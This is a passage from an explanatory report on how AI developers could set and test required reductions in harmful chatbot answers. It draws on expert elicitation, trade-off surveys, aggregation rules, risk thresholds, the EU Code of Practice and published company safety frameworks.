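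But the second round should not aim at agreement. Saeri and colleagues distinguish two kinds of disagreement on their panel. The experts disagreed about who is vulnerable to AI risks, which is largely a factual question that better evidence could settle, and about who is responsible for dealing with those risks, which is largely a question of values. A developer can expect discussion to narrow differences over how many people a chatbot injures. If it also narrows differences over how much an injury matters, a good argument may have persuaded some people, but others may have given in to the majority. Publishing the answers from both rounds, with people's reasons for changing them, would help readers judge which happened.

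Cooke's weights don't suit a requirement, because a requirement is neither true nor false. If an engineer who predicts error rates very accurately requires a 20% reduction, and a patient who predicts them badly requires 70%, the difference in their test results is no reason to give the engineer's requirement three times the weight of the patient's.

The weights could still improve the facts that respondents receive. The claim about model B included an estimate that between 20 and 200 people a week come to harm, and a developer could get that range from experts it had tested with Cooke's method. Testing experts seems better than relying on seniority, since Jiang and colleagues cite research in which years of experience and publication records poorly predicted accuracy. Respondents who state a requirement could also take a short test, such as one on how many more legitimate requests model B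 refuses than model A. The developer should explain the claim again to anyone who fails, rather than give their answers less weight.

SHELF's group agreement is harder to assess, because Jurek and colleagues did apply it to a question about what is worthwhile. The smallest worthwhile improvement varies among patients and clinicians, so they changed the question and asked the specialists to estimate its average over all patients and all clinicians. Experts can be right or wrong about that average, which is a fact about other people's requirements. But a developer that wants to know what clinicians require can ask them, and a survey of 200 clinicians would be better evidence than five people's estimate of what clinicians would say.

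The average also doesn't show how much clinicians differ. The facilitator pointed out that if the average were 10 points, clinicians would want an improvement of at least 10 for about half of patients. The specialists' final curve put most of the probability between 3.5 and 4.5 points, but that range shows only how sure they were of the average. Individual clinicians could want anything from 2 to 8 points without making the curve wider.

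### What AI studies have asked experts

AI researchers have begun to use these protocols to estimate risks, but not to find out what level of risk people accept. Saeri and colleagues' expert panel put the chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030 at 21.5% if companies and governments carried on as before, and at 12% if they took practical, cost-effective precautions. The panel did not say whether 12% would be acceptable, though the researchers themselves argue that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe as intolerable.

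Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) used IDEA in a two-hour online workshop on cybercrime, described in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. They told security experts that a criminal group had a 25% chance of creating working malware without AI. The experts then estimated the chance with AI models of different abilities. Their average estimate was 30% to 35% for the models of the time, and 40% to 65% for a model that could solve the hardest tasks in a standard test. The researchers discarded two people's answers after learning in later conversations that both had misread the question. Only seven people had answered every question, so even a few misreadings could matter a lot.

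Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) later ran a larger project, reported in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They asked nine experts, over two rounds, how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. The researchers hope that policymakers will use such figures to set limits on risk, but do not set any themselves. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose common thresholds for AI companies using their own illustrative numbers, and say that a mature version would partly replace these with estimates obtained through IDEA. Those would also be estimates of how much harm to expect.

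The larger cybercrime project also used language models as simulated experts. The models' probability estimates were close to those of the human experts, but they often predicted smaller increases in quantities such as the number of attacks, and they were less uncertain. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) studies whether language models can stand in for a human panel. Researchers can check a simulated panel's answers to factual questions against real experts or later events. But a simulated patient who demands a 60% reduction has nothing at stake, and nobody has agreed to be bound by its answer. Simulated respondents could help a developer find confusing questions before a survey, but they should not set the required reduction.

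### How to word the question

The simplest format is an open question, such as "What is the smallest reduction that would justify replacing model A?" It doesn't steer people toward a particular answer, but few people have a figure ready, and many will probably choose a round one. A question with fixed options is easier to answer, but it limits what people can say. The Canadian obstetricians, for example, could not ask for more than three weeks.

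The effect of the answer format is hard to measure by comparing separate surveys. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people at a Harvard event, who chose from fixed ranges, gave a median probability of 40% to 60% that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. AI researchers who wrote in their own number in a 2023 survey gave a median of 5%. But people had chosen to attend the event, the wording was slightly different, and AI had advanced in the two years between the surveys, so we can't tell how much of the gap is due to the fixed ranges. A developer could measure the effect by giving each format to a random half of its respondents.

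In a benefit-harm trade-off, the interviewer describes a treatment's burdens and keeps them constant. The interviewer lowers the benefit if the respondent accepts the treatment and raises it if they refuse, until the answer switches. That point is the smallest benefit the respondent considers worthwhile. *The Early and Intensive Motor Training for Spinal Cord Injury Trial* calls this method the most robust way to find the smallest worthwhile benefit. If the method is not feasible, the paper recommends that researchers, clinicians and people with spinal cord injuries agree on a value.

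A discrete choice experiment varies both the burdens and the benefits. Respondents might choose between a filter that prevents 3 harmful answers and wrongly refuses 60 requests, and one that prevents 5 and wrongly refuses 120. From many such choices, a statistician estimates how much weight people give to each feature. If preventing one harmful answer has the same weight as avoiding 20 refusals, the developer can calculate how many harmful answers any filter must prevent, even if the filter wasn't in the survey. But respondents must answer more questions, and the result depends on the statistician's model of how people choose. For a single update with known burdens, the trade-off method is simpler and easier for outsiders to check.

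### What people wanted from an antidepressant

Sahker, Furukawa and colleagues (2024) used the trade-off method in *Estimating the smallest worthwhile difference of antidepressants*, an online survey of 935 people in Britain and the United States. The researchers described depression and the side effects, cost and inconvenience of antidepressants. They also told respondents that about 30 in 100 people improve substantially (their symptoms at least halve) within two months without treatment.

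The researchers then asked respondents whether they would take the drug if some larger number in 100 improved with it, and raised or lowered that number depending on the answer. Someone who would take it only if at least 50 in 100 improved had a smallest worthwhile difference of 20 percentage points.

Sahker and colleagues were most interested in people who had moderate to severe symptoms but were not in treatment, because they resembled patients about to decide. Their median answer was 20 points, compared with 25 for the whole sample, and the middle half of their answers ran from 10 to 30. The researchers estimated the real benefit of the best current drugs at about 15 points, which was enough for roughly one person in three. A treatment could therefore meet a decision value of 15 points in a drug trial even though about two-thirds of these people did not think it worth taking.

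The researchers excluded from these figures 95 people who said they would not take an antidepressant even if it worked for everyone, since they would never be candidates for the drug. When the researchers included these people and assigned them an answer higher than any drug could satisfy, both medians rose by 5 points. Leaving such people out is harder to justify for an AI system that also affects people who never use it.

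In *Estimating the smallest worthwhile difference of recommended psychotherapies for depression*, Sahker, Luo and colleagues (2025) later asked 526 people about psychotherapy. The comparable group again gave a median of 20 points. This is slightly puzzling, because psychotherapy and drugs have quite different burdens. People may find the two about equally burdensome, or they may be drawn to a figure like 20 whatever the treatment. A developer could check for the second possibility by telling half its respondents that a filter makes 60 wrongful refusals and the rest that it makes 300. If both halves ask for the same reduction in harm, they are probably not weighing the refusals.

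*Public acceptance and expectations for Lecanemab* (Tajika, Omae and colleagues, 2026), a study of an expensive drug that slows Alzheimer's disease, gives more reason for caution. The researchers told people in Japan that 50 in 100 patients keep their mental abilities for a year without treatment, and asked how many more the drug would have to help. The median answer was 15, while the drug helps about 8. But in the first survey, a third of the 704 respondents said they would accept the drug for a family member even if it had no benefit.

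Four months later the researchers asked everyone who had answered zero the same questions again, and 204 people replied. Only 111 of them answered zero again. The other 93 had changed their minds or had misread the question the first time. Many of the 111 explained that they hoped the drug would work anyway, or that they feared dementia or would regret not trying. These feelings are understandable, but they are not a judgment that a useless drug is worth its side effects.

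Tajika and colleagues used the new answers and dropped the people who did not reply. They rechecked only the lowest answers, so corrections could only raise the median. Similarly, Anthropic's follow-up could only lower the number of staff who thought its model could replace a researcher. People who asked for 40 points may have been equally confused, but nobody asked them again. A developer that rechecks answers should recheck everyone's or those of a random sample.

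### Anchors and misleading percentages

People's estimates drift towards any number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. In a 1974 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median guess was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45% when it stopped at 65. A trade-off question needs a starting figure, which could influence the result in the same way.

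Sahker and colleagues checked for something like this in the antidepressant study by randomly assigning people to one of two sequences of questions. Both sequences gave the same result. The lecanemab study had no such check because it used a single sequence, which began with a drug that worked for everyone. A chatbot developer could start half the respondents at a 90% reduction and work down, and start the rest at 10% and work up. If the two groups' medians were 70% and 30%, the starting point would have largely determined the answers.

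Respondents to a safety survey need to know the baseline rate of harm and the number of wrongful refusals. But they should not see a possible answer before they give their own, such as the reduction the engineers expect or the figure another company chose. Withholding all numbers to prevent anchoring is not a good solution. Saeri and colleagues gave no figure for how much companies and governments would spend on precautions, because they feared that experts would anchor on it, but they acknowledge that different experts may then have imagined different policies.

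Wording can change people's choices even when the facts are identical. In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 people. When the safer programme was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72% chose it, but only 22% did when it was described as leaving 400 to die, the same outcome. A developer that writes "99.9% of answers are safe" will probably get more lenient requirements than one that writes "10 answers in every 10,000 are harmful". The developer could show respondents both wordings, or show each wording to half of them and measure the difference.

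The choice between relative and absolute reductions also matters. In an experiment that Malenka and colleagues published in 1993, patients chose between two equally effective drugs, and far more chose the one whose benefit was described as a relative reduction in risk. Someone who asks for "a 20% reduction" in harmful answers could mean a fifth fewer harmful answers or 20 fewer in every 100 answers. The second is impossible when only 10 in 10,000 answers are harmful.

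The autism specialists discussed whether to use absolute or percentage changes before they gave any figures. They chose absolute changes because a 5-point fall is a smaller percentage for a severely affected patient than for a mildly affected one, and because the scale starts at 15, so percentages of the score mean little. The number of harmful answers can fall to zero, so a percentage does make sense there. It is still safer to ask each respondent for a count, such as 3 fewer harmful answers in 10,000, then show them the equivalent percentage and ask whether they still agree with their answer.

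### How many refusals is one harmful answer worth?

A developer can also ask respondents how many wrongful refusals they would accept to prevent one harmful answer, and calculate the required reduction from that. Doctors already use an exchange rate of this kind, and it is part of decision curve analysis, a method the statisticians Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006 to judge whether a medical test or prediction model does more good than harm. Suppose a doctor would order a biopsy for any patient with at least a 10% chance of cancer. Among ten patients exactly at that limit, one has cancer, so the doctor in effect accepts nine unnecessary biopsies to find one cancer.

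Someone who acts when the probability of disease is at least *p* treats a false alarm as *p*/(1 − *p*) times as bad as a missed case. If this limit *p* is 10%, a false alarm is one-ninth as bad. The net benefit of a test is the number of cases it finds, minus the number of false alarms multiplied by this fraction, all divided by the number of people tested. If the net benefit is above zero, the test is better than doing nothing. Vickers and Elkin plotted the net benefit for a range of limits, so that doctors who disagree about the right limit can each find the net benefit at their own.

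In an invented example, a chatbot gives 10 harmful answers per 10,000 requests, and a new safeguard would add 60 wrongful refusals. One respondent would accept 20 wrongful refusals for each harmful answer avoided. At that rate, 60 refusals are as bad as 60 ÷ 20 = 3 harmful answers, so the safeguard must prevent at least 3 of the 10 harmful answers, a reduction of 30%. If it prevents 5, the net benefit equals that of preventing 2 harmful answers per 10,000 requests without adding any wrongful refusals.

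Other exchange rates give very different requirements for the same safeguard.

| Refusals accepted per harmful answer avoided | Harmful answers the safeguard must prevent | Required reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6 | 6% |
| 50 | 1.2 | 12% |
| 20 | 3 | 30% |
| 10 | 6 | 60% |
| 5 | 12 | Impossible, because there are only 10 |

The respondent in the last row thinks, not unreasonably, that this safeguard blocks so many legitimate requests that it would not be worth having even if it prevented every harmful answer. A survey that asked only for a percentage would not record this view, because the respondent could not give a figure above 100%.

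The exchange rate is more practical than a percentage because the developer can still apply it when the facts change. If the safeguard turns out to add 80 refusals instead of 60, the respondent who accepts 20 refusals per harmful answer prevented requires 4 fewer harmful answers, a 40% reduction. If it adds 60 refusals but there were only 5 harmful answers to begin with, the respondent still requires 3 fewer, which is now a 60% reduction.

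It also lets the interviewer check whether the answers are consistent. Suppose the same respondent says in a trade-off question that the safeguard must prevent at least 5 harmful answers. That implies a rate of 60 ÷ 5 = 12 refusals per harmful answer, not 20. The interviewer can show the respondent both rates and ask which is closer to what they think.

The calculation assumes that every refusal is equally bad and that 60 refusals are 60 times as bad as one, which may be false. A refusal might only annoy a student for a minute, but the consequences could be much more serious for a nurse who needs to check a drug dose at night. If the safeguard repeatedly refuses the same few people, the burden on them may also be greater than the total suggests. Respondents should know what kinds of request the safeguard blocks. They may need to give separate rates for trivial and serious refusals, and severe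 harms also need a separate rate.

A safeguard also often protects different people from those whose requests it refuses. The exchange rate is then a judgment about fairness between people, so a developer should report whether likely victims and ordinary users give different rates.

### Turning seven answers into one

Suppose seven people have seen the same facts, discussed them and answered again in private. They require reductions in harmful answers of 30%, 40%, 50%, 50%, 60%, 80% and 95%. The developer needs a single decision value and could reasonably choose any of several.

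| Rule | Decision value | People whose requirement it meets |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 50% | 4 of 7 |
| Mean | About 58% | 4 of 7 |
| Enough for six of the seven | 80% | 6 of 7 |
| Enough for everyone | 95% | 7 of 7 |

The median works like a majority vote. Everyone counts equally, and more than half of the group would accept a reduction of 50%. But the median doesn't reflect how much larger a reduction the others require. If the three strictest people all demanded 95%, the median would still be 50%. That may be fair when the seven people are similar and will share the benefits and the risks. It is much less fair if only the three strictest could be harmed, because the majority would then be accepting a risk on behalf of people who had rejected it.

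The mean does take account of how much each person asks for, so someone with a very strict requirement pulls the figure up. But people can therefore shift it by exaggerating. If the person who really wants 60% says 100%, the mean rises from about 58% to about 64%, while the median stays at 50%. The mean also has no clear meaning as a standard. A 58% reduction satisfies the same four people as a 50% reduction, so the extra 8 points make the test harder to pass without meeting anyone else's requirement.

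When people answer with exchange rates, the mean also has the problem that the result depends on whether the developer averages before or after converting the answers to required reductions. Suppose one respondent accepts 10 refusals per harmful answer and another accepts 30. For the safeguard with 60 refusals, they require reductions of 60% and 20%, and the mean is 40%. If the developer averages the exchange rates first, it gets 20 refusals per harmful answer, which requires a reduction of only 30%. With an odd number of respondents, the median avoids this problem because converting the answers does not change who is in the middle.

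Choosing 80% makes the requirement more like consent than a vote. It suits severe or unavoidable harms, because only one of the seven would be exposed to a risk they had not accepted. Requiring 95% would give a single person a veto. Because rejecting an update can leave a worse model in use, the six-of-seven rule makes most sense when a failed test leads to a better safeguard or no release.

The calculation must also account for people who would refuse the system whatever its benefits. If two such people join the seven, the median rises from 50% to 60%, and a reduction of 80% satisfies six people out of nine instead of six out of seven. The mean can no longer be calculated, because these two gave no number. A developer could exclude them, as the antidepressant researchers did, but it would then have to say that its figure represents only people who were open to the system.

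The rule for combining answers can matter as much as the answers themselves. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high answers. Someone could quote the median to reassure the public or the mean to alarm it. Similarly, a developer that has seen the seven answers, and knows that its safeguard reduces harm by 55%, could choose the median because it would pass by the median and fail by the mean. The developer should therefore announce the rule before it collects any answers.

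It should also publish every answer without names, or a chart of them if there are hundreds, along with the reasons people gave and the number who refused or dropped out. A median of 50% could come from seven people who all said 50%, or from three who said 10%, one who said 50% and three who said 95%. In the second case, a regulator or hospital that saw only the median could adopt it without knowing that almost half the group thinks a 50% reduction is far too small.

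## Check the answer against a limit on total harm

The median answer from the seven respondents was a 50% reduction in harmful answers. Suppose a safeguard achieves that, and serious injuries fall by half, from 40 a year to 20. Someone could reasonably think this improvement is worth the extra refusals and still think 20 injuries a year is too many. If the chatbot would have caused only six injuries a year and people would tolerate five, a much smaller reduction would be enough to meet that limit.

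A developer can check for this by comparing the elicited figure with a risk threshold. A risk threshold is the highest total probability or amount of harm that people will tolerate, however large the improvement over the baseline.

### From a limit to a percentage

A simple formula turns the limit into a reduction that the developer can compare with respondents' answers:

> Required reduction = 1 − (tolerated harm ÷ expected harm without the safeguard)

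If a developer expects 40 serious incidents a year and the limit is 5, the required reduction is 1 − 5/40, or 87.5%. If use doubles and expected incidents double to 80, the required reduction rises to 93.75%, although neither the model nor the safeguard has changed.

| Incidents expected per year | Incidents tolerated per year | Required reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 87.5% |
| 80 | 5 | 93.75% |
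| 40 | 2.5 | 93.75% |
| 6 | 5 | About 17% |
| 4 | 5 | None |

In the last row the formula gives a negative number, which means the system would stay within the limit without any safeguard. A safeguard might still be worth having, but the limit does not require one.

The formula's result is only as accurate as the estimate of expected harm. In the template for model B, between 20 and 200 people a week came to harm because of model A's answers. If the limit were 10 people a week, the required reduction could be anywhere from 50% to 95%. The formula also gives the required reduction in real harm, which may fall by less than the number of harmful answers does in a test.

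The developer must also say whether the limit is an average or a ceiling. If incidents happen independently and average five a year, more than five will occur in about 38% of years. To stay at five or fewer in 95% of years, the average must be about 2.6, which raises the required reduction from 87.5% to 93.5%.

A limit on total harm is especially useful when a developer releases one model after another. Suppose each new model cuts the rate of harm per user by 20%, the minimum that respondents asked for, while the number of users grows by 50% between releases. Total harm then rises by 20% with each release. After five releases, incidents have risen from 40 a year to about 100, even though every release met its decision value.

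### The case for and against risk thresholds

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, considered whether AI companies should adopt such limits, which are common in other industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, the risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

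Many industries use two limits in this way. When a risk falls between them, a company must keep reducing it until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. This rule is called ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), and critics call it vague. An AI developer could make it more precise by using the number of wrongful refusals that its respondents would accept to prevent one harmful answer.

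The aviation limit is per flight-hour, so it allows more failures as air traffic grows. A chatbot developer could likewise set its limit per million users. If the number of users then doubled, the expected harm and the tolerated harm would both double, and the required reduction would stay at 87.5%. That is defensible if the extra users benefit and are also the people at risk, but harder to defend for fraud or a biological attack, where most of the possible victims gain nothing from the growth in users.

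The main argument for risk thresholds is that they limit harm itself. AI companies mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs extra safeguards. Such a threshold may be too strict if few people would misuse the ability, or too lax if many would. A risk threshold also lets a company compare different dangers in the same unit, such as expected deaths. As with a decision value, fixing the limit in advance keeps a company from relaxing it after an unwelcome result. A regulator that sets only the limit also leaves companies free to find better safeguards.

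The most serious objection is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, and experts have a poor understanding of why AI systems fail. Companies know what their models can do, but governments hold much of the intelligence about who might attack. Any error in the estimate makes the required reduction wrong too. If the true figure is 40 incidents and the developer estimates 10, the required reduction comes out as 50% instead of 87.5%.

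A company that wants to release its model also has a reason to prefer the low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that separate assessors each estimate one step on the way to harm. Dividing the work this way would make it harder for any one assessor to bias the result.

Koessler and colleagues discuss two further objections. The first is that AI has so many uses that no company can foresee or answer for every effect, so a threshold has to state which effects count. The second is that people disagree about how much harm is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues reply that a company already decides this implicitly whenever it releases a model. That seems right, and it is also a reason for someone other than the company to set the limit. They consider regulators the most legitimate choice.

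But regulators have no settled method for choosing the number. Some look at risks that people already accept, such as the risk of driving. A few, notably in shipping, have weighed costs against benefits. Most appear to have copied limits from other industries or countries. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite found accepted probabilities ranging from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year. If an AI system without safeguards had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing such an accident each year, the first limit would require a 90% reduction and the second a 99.9999% reduction. A developer that says it has adopted "the standard used in other industries" therefore hasn't specified how large a reduction it requires.

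It also matters whether a limit applies to each source of harm or to all of them together. US regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers in a rocket launch, and later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, so the total rose only from 90 to 100 in a million. But if ten AI companies each allow themselves five incidents a year, the public could face 50 a year.

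Koessler and colleagues advise companies to set risk thresholds and use them to help choose capability thresholds, then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them as long as risk estimates remain poor. The same advice suits a decision value. A reduction that a developer calculates from a doubtful estimate is useful for checking respondents' answers, but not for replacing them.

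Two years later, companies had made little progress in connecting capability thresholds to harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that capability thresholds mainly capture whether harm is possible, and often neglect outside factors such as who is likely to attack. Companies therefore find it hard to justify how strong a safeguard has to be. The paper lists defining acceptable risk so that it connects meaningfully to harm as an open problem.

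Ziosi and colleagues also discuss marginal risk, the difference between the risk with a new model and the risk at some baseline. The baseline a company chooses may be human performance, its own previous model, competitors' models or an earlier state of the world. If each company compares its model with the latest ones on the market, every release can add a little risk and still look acceptable. If each release raises the risk by 10%, for example, the risk after ten releases is 2.6 times as high as at the start. A decision value only partly prevents this, because it requires the new model to be better than its baseline but does not limit how many people use it.

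### What the EU asks for and what companies have stated

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, available on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, covers the most advanced models. Companies that sign commit to stating in advance how they will decide whether large-scale risks from a model are acceptable, and to proceeding only if those risks are acceptable.

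For each such risk, a company normally has to define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. It may add risk estimates to these tiers. It must explain why its use of the tiers keeps each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. It must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, but a verbal rating such as "moderate" is enough. A company could therefore follow the code without stating a number that could be used in the formula.

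The code does require a safety margin to allow for a model becoming more capable after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out everything a model can do, and people getting around the safeguards. A developer could include a margin in the formula by aiming below the limit. If the limit is 5 incidents and the developer aims for 2.5, the required reduction rises from 87.5% to 93.75%, the same as if expected harm had doubled. The code does not set the size of the margin, but requires it to be appropriate to the risk.

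The company must also report to the EU's AI Office why it considers the risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. A sharp rise in the number of users would be an obvious one to include.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies choose the acceptable level of risk themselves but cannot adjust it just before a release. This restriction affects when companies choose the limit but does much less to address their conflict of interest, because they can still choose a lenient limit early.

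Few companies had stated a usable limit by the end of 2025. That December, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. All 12 companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would tolerate, and most scored below 10%.

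None of the 12 combined a severity of harm with a probability. OpenAI, for example, defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but did not say what probability of such harm it would accept. xAI also gave numbers of deaths and dollars. The formula also requires the probability that a company would tolerate. If a model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, a company that would tolerate a 0.1% chance needs a 90% reduction, and one that would tolerate 0.001% needs a 99.9% reduction.

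No company documented how it set its tolerance, and almost none scored any points for seeking outside guidance or public input. None set a clear numerical requirement for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them. Stelling and colleagues found that companies often used wording such as "meaningful uplift" without explaining what would count as meaningful.

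The scores are limited evidence. The researchers graded companies' written policies rather than their conduct, and took their standard from an earlier proposal that one of them had led. Their organisation, SaferAI, had also helped write one of the 12 policies. But however the criteria are weighted, none of the policies states a probability, and without one, outsiders can't calculate how much a safeguard has to achieve.

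### A limit that Anthropic derived from threat modelling

In May 2025 Anthropic published a numerical limit in its system card for Claude Opus 4. It had tested how much the model could help people with a written planning task related to biological weapons. One group had only basic internet resources, and other groups could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Each group had 8 to 10 people. Graders scored the plans, and Anthropic defined uplift as the average score of people who used the model divided by the average score of those who did not.

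Anthropic had concluded from its analysis of the threat that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable, and that 5 or more would create significant additional risk. The group without a model scored 25% on average and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, an uplift of 2.53. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, had an uplift of 1.70.

Claude Opus 4 was therefore within the limit, but Anthropic judged the result too close to the limit to rule out the danger. As a precaution, it released the model with the stricter AI Safety Level 3 protections, which Sonnet 4 did not need. Anthropic used its limit much as Koessler and colleagues recommend, as one consideration in the decision rather than as an automatic rule.

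Anthropic's caution was reasonable because the groups were small. It reported both averages with a margin of 13 points. If those margins are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the uplift could plausibly have been between about 1.8 and 3.6. The ratio is also sensitive to the score of the group without a model. If that group had scored 20% instead of 25% and the other group had still scored 63%, the uplift would have been 3.15, which is over the limit.

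Ho and Berg (2025) criticised the limits themselves in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an article for the research group Epoch AI. Readers could not tell where the two figures came from, and Anthropic had not published the marking scheme. With a starting score of 25%, an uplift of 5 would require a score of 125%. If scores cannot exceed 100%, no model could have reached the upper limit in this trial, however dangerous it was. Ho and Berg accept that companies must keep some details secret for safety, but the range of possible scores does not seem to be one of them.

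They also doubt how much a written test reveals about the practical difficulties of making a weapon. Anthropic called such tests substantially weaker stand-ins for real attempts, and every participant made at least one critical mistake. A plan that scores 63% is no more dangerous than one that scores 25% if both would fail, so the ratio of scores does not measure the ratio of harm. Ho and Berg still consider the stricter protections largely justified, because the evidence could not rule out the danger.

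Even a well-founded uplift limit differs from a decision value. It limits how much a model may increase risk compared with a world without the model, whereas a decision value sets how much a safeguard must reduce harm. Anthropic ran the trial without safeguards, so the result showed that the model might need them but not how effective they had to be.

A developer needs counts of harm to convert between a limit on total harm and a required percentage reduction. Suppose 10 attacks a year would happen anyway, a model without safeguards would raise that to 30, and the public would tolerate 5 additional attacks. The safeguard must then prevent 15 of the 20 attacks that the model adds, a 75% reduction. Those 15 are only 50% of all 30 attacks, so the developer has to state which total the percentage refers to. Koessler and colleagues also recommend stating increases in absolute terms, since a 5%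 rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

Anthropic's later system cards rely less on ratios of this kind. For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, Anthropic set "benchmarks of notable capability". In one trial, 12 biologists used the model to write a laboratory protocol that could go fatally wrong in 18 ways. Anthropic would have considered an average of fewer than 1.8 such failures notable, and the actual average was 4.3. This benchmark is an improvement because it doesn't depend on how well a comparison group performs, but it marks notable performance rather than intolerable harm. Anthropic also acknowledged that its overall conclusion, that catastrophic risks remained low, involved judgment calls.

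By September 2026, Anthropic was relying heavily on expert ratings in its card for Claude Mythos 5.1. It said it was difficult to be fully confident whether a model could significantly help people with basic training to make known weapons. It therefore treated the model as if it could, applied the corresponding safeguards, and described the remaining risk as "low, but still not negligible". Assuming the worst about a model avoids the need for a precise uplift limit, but it makes the strength of the safeguards more important. Outsiders cannot tell from "low" how large a reduction the safeguards have to achieve.

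### When the two figures disagree

Respondents may ask for a 50% reduction when the formula gives 87.5%. Before choosing between the two, the developer should find out whether respondents understood how much harm their answer would allow. Rearranging the formula gives that amount:

> Remaining harm = expected harm × (1 − reduction)

With 40 expected incidents, a 50% reduction leaves 20. The developer can show each respondent how many incidents their answer would leave and ask whether they still agree with that answer. As with any recheck, the developer should ask everyone, and only after they have given a first answer without seeing the calculated 87.5%.

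Some people will change their answers because they had not realised how many incidents would remain. Others may still think that a useful system justifies 20 incidents. They disagree with whoever set the limit, and further calculation will not settle that disagreement. The panel has no authority to relax a limit that a regulator set with public consultation, but if the company chose the limit alone, the panel's answer is a good reason to reconsider it.

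When a well-founded limit is stricter than the panel's threshold, a new product should have to meet both. Suppose a safeguard prevents 60% of 40 incidents, leaving 16. Respondents would accept the safeguard, but the total is more than three times the limit. The developer could improve the safeguard or restrict the product to fewer than a third of the planned users. If the risk is spread evenly among users, that restriction would reduce the total to five.

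The limit should be applied differently when a new model would replace an existing one. If the old model causes 40 incidents a year and the new one would cause 16, blocking the update because 16 is above the limit leaves people with the more dangerous model. The decision value should determine whether the new model replaces the old one, and the limit whether the company may keep offering the service in its present form. The company could release the update but restrict risky uses until the total falls below five. Koessler and colleagues suggest other consequences for exceeding a threshold, such as further tests, or notifying the board or a regulator with the power to veto the decision.

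Sometimes the panel asks for a larger reduction than the limit requires. If respondents ask for 80% and the formula gives 50%, the developer should first check that the respondents have not overestimated the harm, and then normally keep 80%. Staying within the limit shows only that the remaining harm is tolerable. Respondents may have good reasons to think that a smaller reduction does not justify the refusals that come with it.

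The expected harm will often be so uncertain that the formula cannot show whether the panel's answer is strict enough. If, for example, the formula gives a range of 50% to 95% and the panel asks for 70%, the choice should depend on how bad a mistake would be. For deaths or other irreversible harm, it seems right to require 95%, or to limit access until better evidence narrows the range. For less serious harm that the developer can detect and correct quickly, 70% is a reasonable starting point.

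The developer should decide how it will handle such conflicts before it knows either figure. Koessler and colleagues would allow a developer to leave a capability threshold unchanged even when risk estimates suggest it is too lax, if the model's benefits are substantial or the estimates seem unreliable. Either reason can be sound, but a developer under pressure to release a model can nearly always find one. If the developer overrides the limit, it should publish the two figures, the estimate of harm behind them and the name of the person who made the decision.

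## Turn the agreed value into a pass rule

A developer that has settled on a 50% reduction still has to specify which test results will count as showing it. If it tries 40 prompts on each model and harmful answers fall from four to two, the estimated reduction is 50%, but chance could easily produce a fall of that size. So the pass rule has to state how large the reduction must be, how many cases the developer will test, and how strong the evidence must be.

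### The smallest test that can support the value

Roychoudhury and colleagues give a formula for the smallest trial in which an estimate exactly equal to the decision value is also statistically significant:

> Minimum sample size = variance × z² ÷ (null value − decision value)²

The variance measures how much individual results scatter. The number z is how many standard errors an estimate must be from the null value to count as significant. It is 1.96 if the limit on false alarms is 2.5%, and 1.28 if the limit is 10%.

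For hazard ratios, statisticians work with logarithms, and the variance is 4 when the two groups are the same size. The logarithm of the null value, 1, is 0, and the logarithm of 0.80 is −0.223. A decision value of 0.80 with a 2.5% limit therefore requires 4 × 1.96² ÷ 0.223², or 309 events. For the lung-cancer trial, with a decision value of 0.70 and a 10% limit, the formula gives 4 × 1.28² ÷ 0.357², or 52 events, and the team planned for 70.

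If nobody can agree on a decision value, Roychoudhury and colleagues suggest choosing a sample size large enough to give a precise estimate. For example, 462 events are enough to estimate a hazard ratio to within about 20%. An AI developer could do the same and let each hospital or regulator compare the result with its own requirement.

### Why a system that just meets the value passes half the time

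If a drug's true hazard ratio is exactly 0.70, the estimate is about as likely to land above 0.70 as below it. Enrolling more patients brings the estimate closer to 0.70 without making either side more likely, so the chance of passing stays at about 50%. The extra patients only help distinguish drugs that are better than the decision value from drugs that are worse.

| True hazard ratio | Chance of a go with 52 events | Chance of a go with 70 events |
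|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88.7% | 92.0% |
| 0.6 | 71.1% | 74.0% |
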